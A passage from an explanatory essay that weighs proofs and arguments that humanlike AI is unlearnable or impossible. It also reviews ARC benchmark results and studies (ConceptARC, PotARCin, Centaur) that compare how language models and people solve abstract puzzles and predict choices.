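4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, because the learner may succeed only with the small probability δ(n), and keep the best program. If δ(n) is 1%, then after 500 runs there is less than a 1% chance that every run has failed.
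5. If the best program beats chance by a non-negligible margin, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise answer that the second does.

If a perfect short program exists, at least one of the learner's runs will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance by about ε(n). If no short program does appreciably better than chance, no run can produce one. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability in polynomial time. Assuming the common belief about NP, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so the fast learner cannot exist.

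### Counting the possible rules

A search can quickly become unmanageable as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a machine has to learn a rule that answers yes or no to each situation, and each situation consists of n binary inputs. There are 2<sup>n</sup> situations, and each can have either answer, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> possible rules. With one input there are four: always yes, always no, copy the input, and reverse it.

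| Inputs (n) | Situations | Possible yes/no rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup> |

A computer that checked a billion rules a second would finish the list for five inputs in about four seconds. It would need almost 600 years for six inputs and about 10<sup>22</sup> years for seven. Any real human situation takes far more than seven binary digits to describe.

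But a problem can be tractable even when it has a huge number of candidate solutions. Suppose the engineer knows that the right rule answers yes if an odd number of the inputs in some particular set are 1. With 100 inputs, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> rules of this form, far too many to check one at a time. Yet each example gives the engineer one equation about which inputs belong to the set. Slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to solve the equations by elimination, much as in school algebra.

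The perfect programs in Hirahara's hard cases compute rules of exactly this form. Hirahara remarks that it is easy to find a rule that fits the data in these cases, and that the hard part is deciding whether the rule can be compressed into a short enough program. The Ingenia Theorem takes its hardness from these cases, so that hardness comes from a tight limit on program size. Van Rooij and colleagues treat this limit as computer memory, and note that an engineer can buy more. With room for roughly one more digit per input, Dr. Ingenia could learn the rule in these cases. Theorists can show that some other rules are hard to learn even with plenty of memory, but they rely on stronger assumptions to do so, such as the security of certain codes.

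### Guerzhoy's refutation

A more basic objection is that nobody has connected these hard cases with human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two ways. When they introduce Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is any distribution from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem that a computer can sample quickly. The second step of the procedure gives these samples to Dr. Ingenia's learner, which only had to work on human data, so nothing guarantees that it will work on them.

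If the learner has to handle only human behaviour, the second step can fail and there is no contradiction. If it has to handle every distribution, the proof works, but "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the problem, because the theorem would show that no fast learner can learn every rule a computer can apply quickly. Computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical theory of learning in 1984.

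Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The proof uses no fact about people, so the mathematics would stay the same if human behaviour were replaced with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, which a neural network did successfully in 2012. In case someone replies that the network succeeded by luck at an intractable task, Guerzhoy adds that the proof would also imply that a much simpler task is intractable, that of telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness.

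The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the hardest cases are. Guerzhoy compares it to assuming that a given SAT problem is hard because SAT is NP-hard in general. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, and a computer can solve it quickly when each condition involves at most two variables. Showing that a given SAT problem is hard therefore requires examining that problem. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, describe this as a general difficulty in the field. Statistical problems are about average cases, so researchers have struggled to prove them hard using standard assumptions about the worst case.

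This also undermines the claim that real engineers face an even harder task than Dr. Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues made the imaginary task easier by supplying perfect data and setting a low standard for success, but harder by requiring the learner to cope with distributions that no human ever produced. Nobody has shown which change matters more, so the real task could be easier than the imaginary one.

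Guerzhoy reports one defence, made in the original paper and in a post by van Rooij, that the distribution D in the proof is not completely arbitrary because a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. This condition excludes very little. It allows a distribution in which "people" respond to every remark with its cryptographic hash, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble, or with strings that no one would say in any language. The proof might still succeed if human behaviour were nearly arbitrary in the relevant sense, but van Rooij and colleagues do not show that it is. The refutation later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

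### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not rule out a better proof, but identifies several barriers to one. The first is that "humanlike" needs an exact definition. Human behaviour must be defined mathematically before anyone can show that a hard problem reduces to learning it, and so far D is only an informal name for whatever one would observe in people.

To succeed at AI-by-Learning, a program only has to produce humanlike behaviour more often than chance by a non-negligible margin. A program that responds to every remark with "I don't know" might meet this condition. People say this fairly often, so the response might be humanlike in one situation out of a hundred, whereas a random string of letters almost never would be. If that share does not shrink sharply as situations become more complex, the program would solve AI-by-Learning for human conversation without having learned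 anything. The low bar was meant to make the theorem more impressive, but it seems trivial to clear for human behaviour, which suggests that the distributions that make the problem hard are not distributions of human behaviour. Setting a higher bar would require a definition of humanlike behaviour, which is missing.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless hold that existing AI systems fail to meet even this standard, and that they will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much they improve. The second claim could be true of an excellent imitation. If each situation is described by 100 binary digits, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible situations, so a program that erred in one out of a thousand would still be wrong in about 10<sup>27</sup>.

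Another barrier is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the examples equally well. Suppose a yes-or-no rule has four binary inputs and the learner has seen the right answer for 12 of the 16 possible situations. Sixteen rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the four missing answers. For any unseen situation, eight of these rules give yes and eight give no, so a learner with no preference among them can only guess. The "no free lunch" theorems generalize this result, showing that no learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

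Real problems are not a random selection from all possible ones, and a learner whose bias suits a problem can do very well on it. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, meaning that it looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. That bias suits photographs, because an ear looks the same wherever it appears. A proof that humanlike behaviour is unlearnable would have to show that no feasible learner has a bias that suits it. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find such a bias, but knows of no proof that they can't.

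Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists. A child learns to talk and behave as people do within a few years, from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia could collect. If cognition is computation, then the child's learning is computation too. Children also have bodies, adults who correct them, and brains shaped by evolution, so their success does not show that engineers can build a machine that learns as well. But it does make it hard to believe that no method can learn human behaviour.

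Guerzhoy makes a similar argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce organisms that use language, then either their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident or the common belief about NP is false. The argument does not directly address the Ingenia Theorem, because natural selection did not work from samples of human behaviour. It better answers the broader claim by van Rooij and colleagues that there is "just no way" to automate the creation of minds.

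One might try to repair the proof by choosing a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can follow algorithms that encrypt messages, and if they use a one-time pad (a secret random key used only once), nobody can predict the encrypted message without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this makes the problem unlearnable only by hiding the relevant information. Because people have small working memories, they carry out long procedures on paper. If the training data include what they write down, the learning may become easy, and if the data leave it out, the learner's failure is uninteresting. It is also doubtful that people can follow every possible algorithm. They may use only familiar ones, and the code for these could be in the training data. A successful repair would need a behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

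None of this shows that AGI is achievable. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable, and they are right to object to that word whether or not their theorem holds. But even a sound proof of intractability would not imply their forecast that any system built in the next few decades will almost certainly be nothing like a human mind. Such a proof shows how the number of steps grows as n increases, but not how many steps are needed at any particular n. A method that takes 1.0001<sup>n</sup> steps is exponential, yet it takes only about 22,000 steps when n is 100,000.

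### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that there could be a perfect sample of human behaviour, which van Rooij and colleagues assume their engineer has. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith write of language that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) sets out their argument step by step and replies to it.

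Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematical model can adequately predict the brain, because it is a complex system. By this they mean that its behaviour depends on a long stretch of its past, not just its last few states, and that averaging over time and place loses essential information. A model might fit the past, but its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". They also argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a model that can adequately predict it. On this argument, AGI is impossible, and so is a machine that surpasses people.

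Rapaport objects that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system or that no possible mathematics could do it. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but most of their evidence supports only the first. They survey existing methods and find none adequate. They admit that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that a sufficient advance would have to exceed the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He contrasts it with Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result, known as the halting problem, as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof.

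Rapaport also denies that a machine needs such an exact model. Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, so Rapaport suggests comparing the number of serious accidents that human drivers and self-driving cars have. He adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would fly worse than one who thought about temperature and pressure, despite knowing more.

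Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they ask only for adequate models, not perfect ones, and that exponentially growing errors soon make a model inadequate. This is a serious problem for long predictions, but less serious for a machine that can keep observing, as weather forecasters do when they start each day's forecast from new measurements. A machine in conversation can make one reply, wait for the answer and continue from there, without having to predict the next hour of talk. Researchers would need experiments to find out how much error such a machine can tolerate, and the answer will vary by task.

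Experience has already gone against one of their claims, that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he thought it did not understand what it produced. Language models have improved a great deal since.

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that engineers must emulate the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies the process, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who say that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. They may be right that emulation is out of reach, but simulation doesn't require it. Rapaport's reply does not show that anyone can build humanlike AI by simulation, and he presents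 the unsolved parts of cognition as research problems.

### If such a proof succeeded

If somebody overcame all these barriers and proved that no feasible learner could approximate human behaviour from examples, engineers would have to abandon one way of making humanlike machines. The proof would not settle whether they could make machines that surpass people, because AI-by-Learning counts a response as correct only if a person might give it. By this standard, a chess program fails if it wins with a move no human would play, and so does a program that finds a proof beyond the reach of any mathematician. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if one proof could cover both, but their formal problem defines only the humanlike kind.

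A machine can succeed in science and planning without resembling people. It can train directly on results, such as whether a proof is valid or a delivery arrives on time, by trying many things and keeping what works. It may still meet intractable problems, since finding the best plan is often NP-hard. But people cannot find the best plan either, so a machine can surpass them by finding a better plan than theirs. Rapaport mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. It is intractable in general, but computers solve some versions of it.

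Persuasion is closer to imitation, because a persuader has to anticipate how people will react. But predicting whether a voter will respond to a certain message is much easier than reproducing everything the voter might do. A proof that such predictions are impossible would also imply that market research, which relies on them, cannot work.

Landgrebe and Smith's case against superintelligence relies on their premise that a machine must first emulate the brain. Without that premise, limits on modeling the brain don't apply to machines that work differently. A machine that isn't humanlike could also still be dangerous. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but Rapaport remarks that a machine with both faults might still "rule the world".

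## Experiments on how machines solve abstract puzzles

A proof about learning from examples cannot show how a particular machine reaches its answers, but experimenters can learn more about this by collecting more than the answers. In two recent studies of abstract puzzles, researchers asked language models to state the rule behind each answer, or to use one rule in five different ways.

Both studies rely on psychologists' distinction between performance, the score on a test, and competence, the ability behind it. A student who has memorized last year's answers can perform well without the competence. People can also have the competence but perform badly. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 conference talk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes Jean Piaget's observation that babies under about nine months do not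 search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Piaget concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think that babies do know this, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements they need.

### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to keep only what lies inside the largest rectangle. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct.

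Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience, so each ARC puzzle requires the system to work out a rule from a handful of examples. To make comparisons with people fair, he built the puzzles from what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge: the understanding that the world consists of objects, the ability to compare small quantities, and a grasp of simple geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment. Chollet argued that ARC could therefore measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". If so, a high score would be evidence for both step 2, the shared ability, and step 3, general intelligence.

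For several years programs did poorly. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve more than 85% of 100 unpublished puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. Soon afterwards the foundation that runs the competition tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before answering). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 76% of another unpublished set at the lower of two levels of computing power and 88% at the higher, where the computing cost nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

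The comparison with humans depends on who is tested. Solim LeGris and colleagues found that ordinary volunteers averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, mentions two people who scored 97% and 98% on the original unpublished puzzles.

ARC Prize has since released two harder versions, and machines have caught up with each one faster than with the one before.

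| Version | Released | Early machine scores | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) | 2019 | 54% for the 2024 competition's best entry | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 0% for plain language models, under 10% for reasoning models | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% | 100% |

The scores in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 achieved all three, sharing the first with several other models. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the original. When ARC Prize (2025) released it, at least two people had solved each puzzle. In early December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model had reached only 37.6% and that the winner of that year's competition had scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next year's winner scored 91.25% with an open-source program that runs offline.

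### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error does poorly.

ARC Prize (2026) announced that "Humans score 100%", meaning that people can solve every game, not that a typical person gets full marks. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

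The best models scored below 1% until the summer of 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The model was the same, so the lower score understated its ability to work out the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

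Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers such settings fair if they are general and available to every user, but objects to software built for the test. His view seems reasonable, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. But Astra may not have played as people do, because it tracked objects, coordinates and plans in its own dense, code-like shorthand, and the human volunteers probably didn't.

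In the spring, before these gains, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize calls Astra's result progress towards generalization but does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real situations often have neither.

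### Grading the rule as well as the answer

A score on any of these tests doesn't show how the model found its answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined this with ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks in the same format, with 30 tasks for each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They gave the tasks to three reasoning models from 2025 and asked for the finished grid and the rule in plain English. They then compared the results with volunteers' answers and rules from an earlier study.

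People saw the grids as pictures. The models received them either as pictures or as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9. Nearly all published ARC scores come from the text version. In some runs the models could also write and run Python programs. The table gives the percentage of grids that each model got right at medium reasoning effort.

| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
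|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73% | – |

One might conclude from the text scores alone that o3 reasons about these concepts slightly better than people do, and from the image scores that it can barely reason about them.

The stated rules suggest that both conclusions are wrong. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else. An incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

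In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. A person's rule was "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude, working from the text version, instead wrote a rule to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest. Claude's rule fits the examples and gave the right answer to the test.

An invented row shows why the difference matters. Its cells are blue, red and green, which the text version writes as 1, 2, 3. Each number occurs once and the second smallest is 2, so Claude's rule gives red, which is in the middle. Swapping the first two cells makes the row 2, 1, 3. The middle colour is now blue, but Claude's rule still gives red. The rule worked on the first row only because the colour codes happened to be in order, and a person looking at the picture cannot see the codes.

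The next table covers only the tasks that each solver got right, with the models using text and Python.

| Rule given with a correct answer | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers in text came with a rule that missed the intended concept, compared with about 9% of people's. The figure for people leaves out the 19% of cases where their rule was missing or too vague to classify.

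When the tasks were presented as text, the score overstated o3's competence with the intended concepts. The published percentages imply that o3 gave the right grid on 76% of all 480 tasks but stated the intended rule on only about 57%. Gemini gave the right grid on 60% and stated the intended rule on 46%. Claude was an exception, giving the right grid on 55% of tasks and stating the intended rule on about 57%.

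When the puzzles were shown as images, the scores understated how often all three models found the intended rule. With Python, o3 stated the rule on 40.0% of tasks but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. The gap was larger for Gemini, at 23.5% against 5.8%, and smaller for Claude, at 14.4% against 6.9%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. A model could therefore find the rule but fail to produce the correct grid, much as a baby can know where a toy is but be unable to reach it. The required answer format also lowered one score on the text versions. Claude scored 60.2% without Python, but would have scored 72.5% if the graders had accepted correct grids with stray brackets or commas.

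A model could find an answer one way and describe it another, so the researchers checked whether each grid followed from the model's stated rule, even if the rule was wrong. Over 90% did. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models work, though a model might still have composed its rule after finding the answer. Classifying the rules also took judgement. Four people independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times on only slightly more than half of the tasks, so the percentages describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies.

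In a further test, which needed no judgement about rules, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", leaving every puzzle logically unchanged. The score of a later model, GPT-5.2, fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in the other. They infer that models have adapted too closely to the usual digits, probably because the models trained on ARC puzzles. Part of the drop might instead have occurred because unfamiliar symbols are harder for the model to read.

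### Five uses of one rule

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than answer one kind of question. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues used this idea to test language models. They introduced the term "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers the standard questions correctly but fails closely related ones that any person who could answer the standard questions would also get right. They argue that passing an exam designed for people shows that a machine understands a concept only if the machine's misunderstandings resemble human ones. Otherwise, the exam may not include the questions that would reveal those misunderstandings.

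Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to 400 of the original ARC puzzles. For each one, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule on any suitable grid.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes.
- **Generation:** invent a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
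- **Inversion:** work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The researchers tested five models from early 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort. The proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored 84–89% on the ordinary task of completing a grid. When a model had to succeed at all five uses of a rule, the whole group's scores fell to 21–58%.

Much of this fall is arithmetic. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of five unrelated tasks will succeed at all five only 59% of the time. The researchers therefore calculated an independence baseline by multiplying each model's five separate success rates. For GPT-5.4 this gives

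0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.34

so it would have passed all five on 34% of puzzles if success at one use had no connection with success at another. At the other extreme, if every puzzle that a model passed on its weakest use were one that it also passed on the other four, its combined score would equal its score on that weakest use.

| | Ordinary score | If the uses were unconnected | All five uses | Weakest single use |
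|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 40.0% | 58.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 34.0% | 46.6% | 73.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 20.1% | 38.6% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 30.2% | 37.6% | 66.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 8.1% | 20.6% | 42.4% |

Every model beat its baseline, so its successes tended to fall on the same puzzles, perhaps partly because some puzzles are easy in every form. But every model also fell well short of its score on its weakest single use, so it often managed one use of a rule and failed another. The ordinary score did not predict this well. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but roughly matched Claude on all five uses.

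Some failures came from unreliability rather than from gaps between one use and another. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five uses. Trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%. Varying the question revealed more failures, but repeating the same question would have revealed most of them.

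The clearest evidence of Potemkin understanding comes from cases where a model had already written a program that worked on the puzzle's own grids. Beger and colleagues emphasize that when such a model then gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. But a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, so the models' error rates are more informative. In the study, these models misjudged 3–17% of the pairs shown to them and failed to invent a valid pair 7–22% of the time, depending on the model. A person who could write the program would probably do better, though nobody has tested this.

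The scores were much lower on 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, where only 1–8% of attempts passed all five uses. Prior exposure may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic have trained models on the public ARC puzzles. The new puzzles were also harder, and the models scored only 17–64% on them even without the five-use requirement, so that requirement does not explain the whole drop.

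PotARCin has no formal human comparison. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could complete the grid, but it did not measure how well people do on the five uses. Most people cannot write a program, so they would fail the definition task however well they understood the rule. The results show that these models' competence was patchier than their ordinary scores suggested, but they do not show that it was below a typical person's.

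### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell, who worked on both studies, wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists also test subjects who may succeed or fail for reasons that an adult human would not expect. In her talk she proposed six principles:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other beings. An expression that looks like a happy grin on a monkey is a sign of terror.
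2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse failures, and accept negative results.

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important and says that AI researchers largely ignore it. Her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans answered correctly even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for tiny changes of expression that signaled when to stop.

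Control experiments can take years to settle a question. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that babies' choices depended on the bouncing. The original team challenged that result in 2015. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

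Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the third principle to letter puzzles, such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had matched people on these. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did much worse.

The ConceptARC study needs a similar control. People saw pictures, while the models that did well were given numbers, so the format might partly explain why their rules differed. People given rows of digits might also start sorting them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others have treated high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that their results count against that inference whatever people would do with digits.

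### Whether only human strategies count

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf object to the standard, and describe two kinds of human-centred bias in tests of language models. One is to take a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something unrelated to that ability caused the failure. The other is to deny a model's competence because it succeeds by a strategy that people do not use.

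Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give examples of the first bias from animals and machines. Dogs seemed unable to track a hidden reward that an experimenter had moved inside a container, but later work showed that the container distracted them. Language models made mistakes adding large numbers partly because their software splits long numbers into uneven chunks, and they improved greatly when researchers reduced this problem. Beger and colleagues take the same care with images, crediting the models with rules that their scores did not show.

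The second bias is a more serious problem for the ConceptARC study, because the study's grading rewards rules that resemble human ones. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini decided whether to erase a cell by checking whether it touched an empty region that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers classed this rule as unintended because it uses connections between cells rather than the idea of containment. But a region is outside a closed outline if and only if a path leads from it to the edge without crossing the outline. Gemini's method may need some adjustment for thick shapes, but it captures much of what "outside" means, so marking it down as a shortcut seems to penalize Gemini for being unlike a person.

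Claude's rule about the second-smallest number, by contrast, fails as soon as the colours change places, which is a flaw whether or not one favours human strategies. A fairer measure of competence would therefore assess how widely a rule works, regardless of whether a person would have thought of it. PotARCin comes closer to this standard, because a program checks the answers and a model may use any method to reach them. It is still human-centred in one respect, because a few examples usually fit several rules and the program accepts only answers that follow the rule the puzzle's designer chose.

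Beger and colleagues accept that unhuman reasoning can be valuable in science, for example in finding patterns in proteins, and they do not call unintended rules wrong. They want models to grasp human abstractions so that people can understand the models and work with them. That is a good reason to measure whether a model is humanlike, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of its capability.

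### Evidence for step 2 and step 4

These experiments bear mainly on step 2, and the results are mixed. When the 2025 models solved a ConceptARC task in text, they usually stated the same rule that a person would, which is some evidence of a shared ability. But they relied on other rules two or three times as often as people did, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of the human concept when it comes from one of these models than when it comes from a person. Nobody has yet published a similar analysis of the models that now score close to 100%.

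Sceptics about step 4, the move to superintelligence, would need to show that unhumanlike rules limit what a machine can achieve. They could track successive models to see whether those that rely more on narrow rules do worse on new problems in science or engineering, and whether larger models keep the same weakness. The ConceptARC data contain a small hint to the contrary, since extra reasoning effort made o3 more successful without making it noticeably more humanlike. On text without Python, raising the effort from low to medium increased its score from 68% to 77%, but the share of all tasks on which it stated the intended rule hardly changed, from about 54% to 55%.

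Those who expect superintelligence would need different evidence. People can solve every ARC puzzle, so a perfect score cannot show how far a machine might surpass them. ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids this limit by counting actions, and Astra used about half as many per level as the human baseline. To support step 4, researchers would have to find such an advantage in many fields, on problems no person has solved, and show that it keeps growing as developers add computing power and data.

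## Models trained to predict human choices

A psychologist can deliberately try to make a model resemble people by training it on records of what people did, whereas nobody built the models in the ARC studies to solve puzzles as people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with a language model called Centaur. Marcel Binz's institute announced it under the headline *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The phrase "thinks like us" is the most literal form of step 2, the claim of a shared ability.

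### Training Centaur

The New York Times (2025) reports that Binz could do little more than play with language models while companies kept their code private. In 2023 Meta released Llama, a model that scientists could download and modify. Binz's team then gathered 160 psychological experiments, containing about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people, and rewrote them by hand as English text. Many of the experiments are games that involve learning and making decisions, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

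The team fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1, which means they trained it further on specialised data. They left its 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, unchanged and trained only a set of new ones amounting to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training score, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than how the experimenters had worded the instructions. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

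### New people and altered tasks

For each experiment, the team kept 10% of the participants out of the training data and tested whether Centaur could predict their choices. They scored it by negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

Here N is the number of choices, and each p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A perfect predictor scores 0, and guessing at random between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The team compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of which psychologists had designed for one kind of experiment.

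| Test (lower scores are better) | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave every choice people actually made a probability of 64%, and 0.56 if it gave each one 57%. Centaur's advantage over the specialised models is therefore moderate, but Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

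The game with a new story is the two-step task, which critics also used. A player picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one. The player then picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly. A simple player repeats whichever spaceship came before a reward. A planning player considers where the spaceships usually go, and after finding treasure on a rare trip will switch to the other spaceship, because it usually flies to that alien's planet. People use both strategies. Centaur was trained on the spaceship version and then tested on people who had played the same game with magic carpets.

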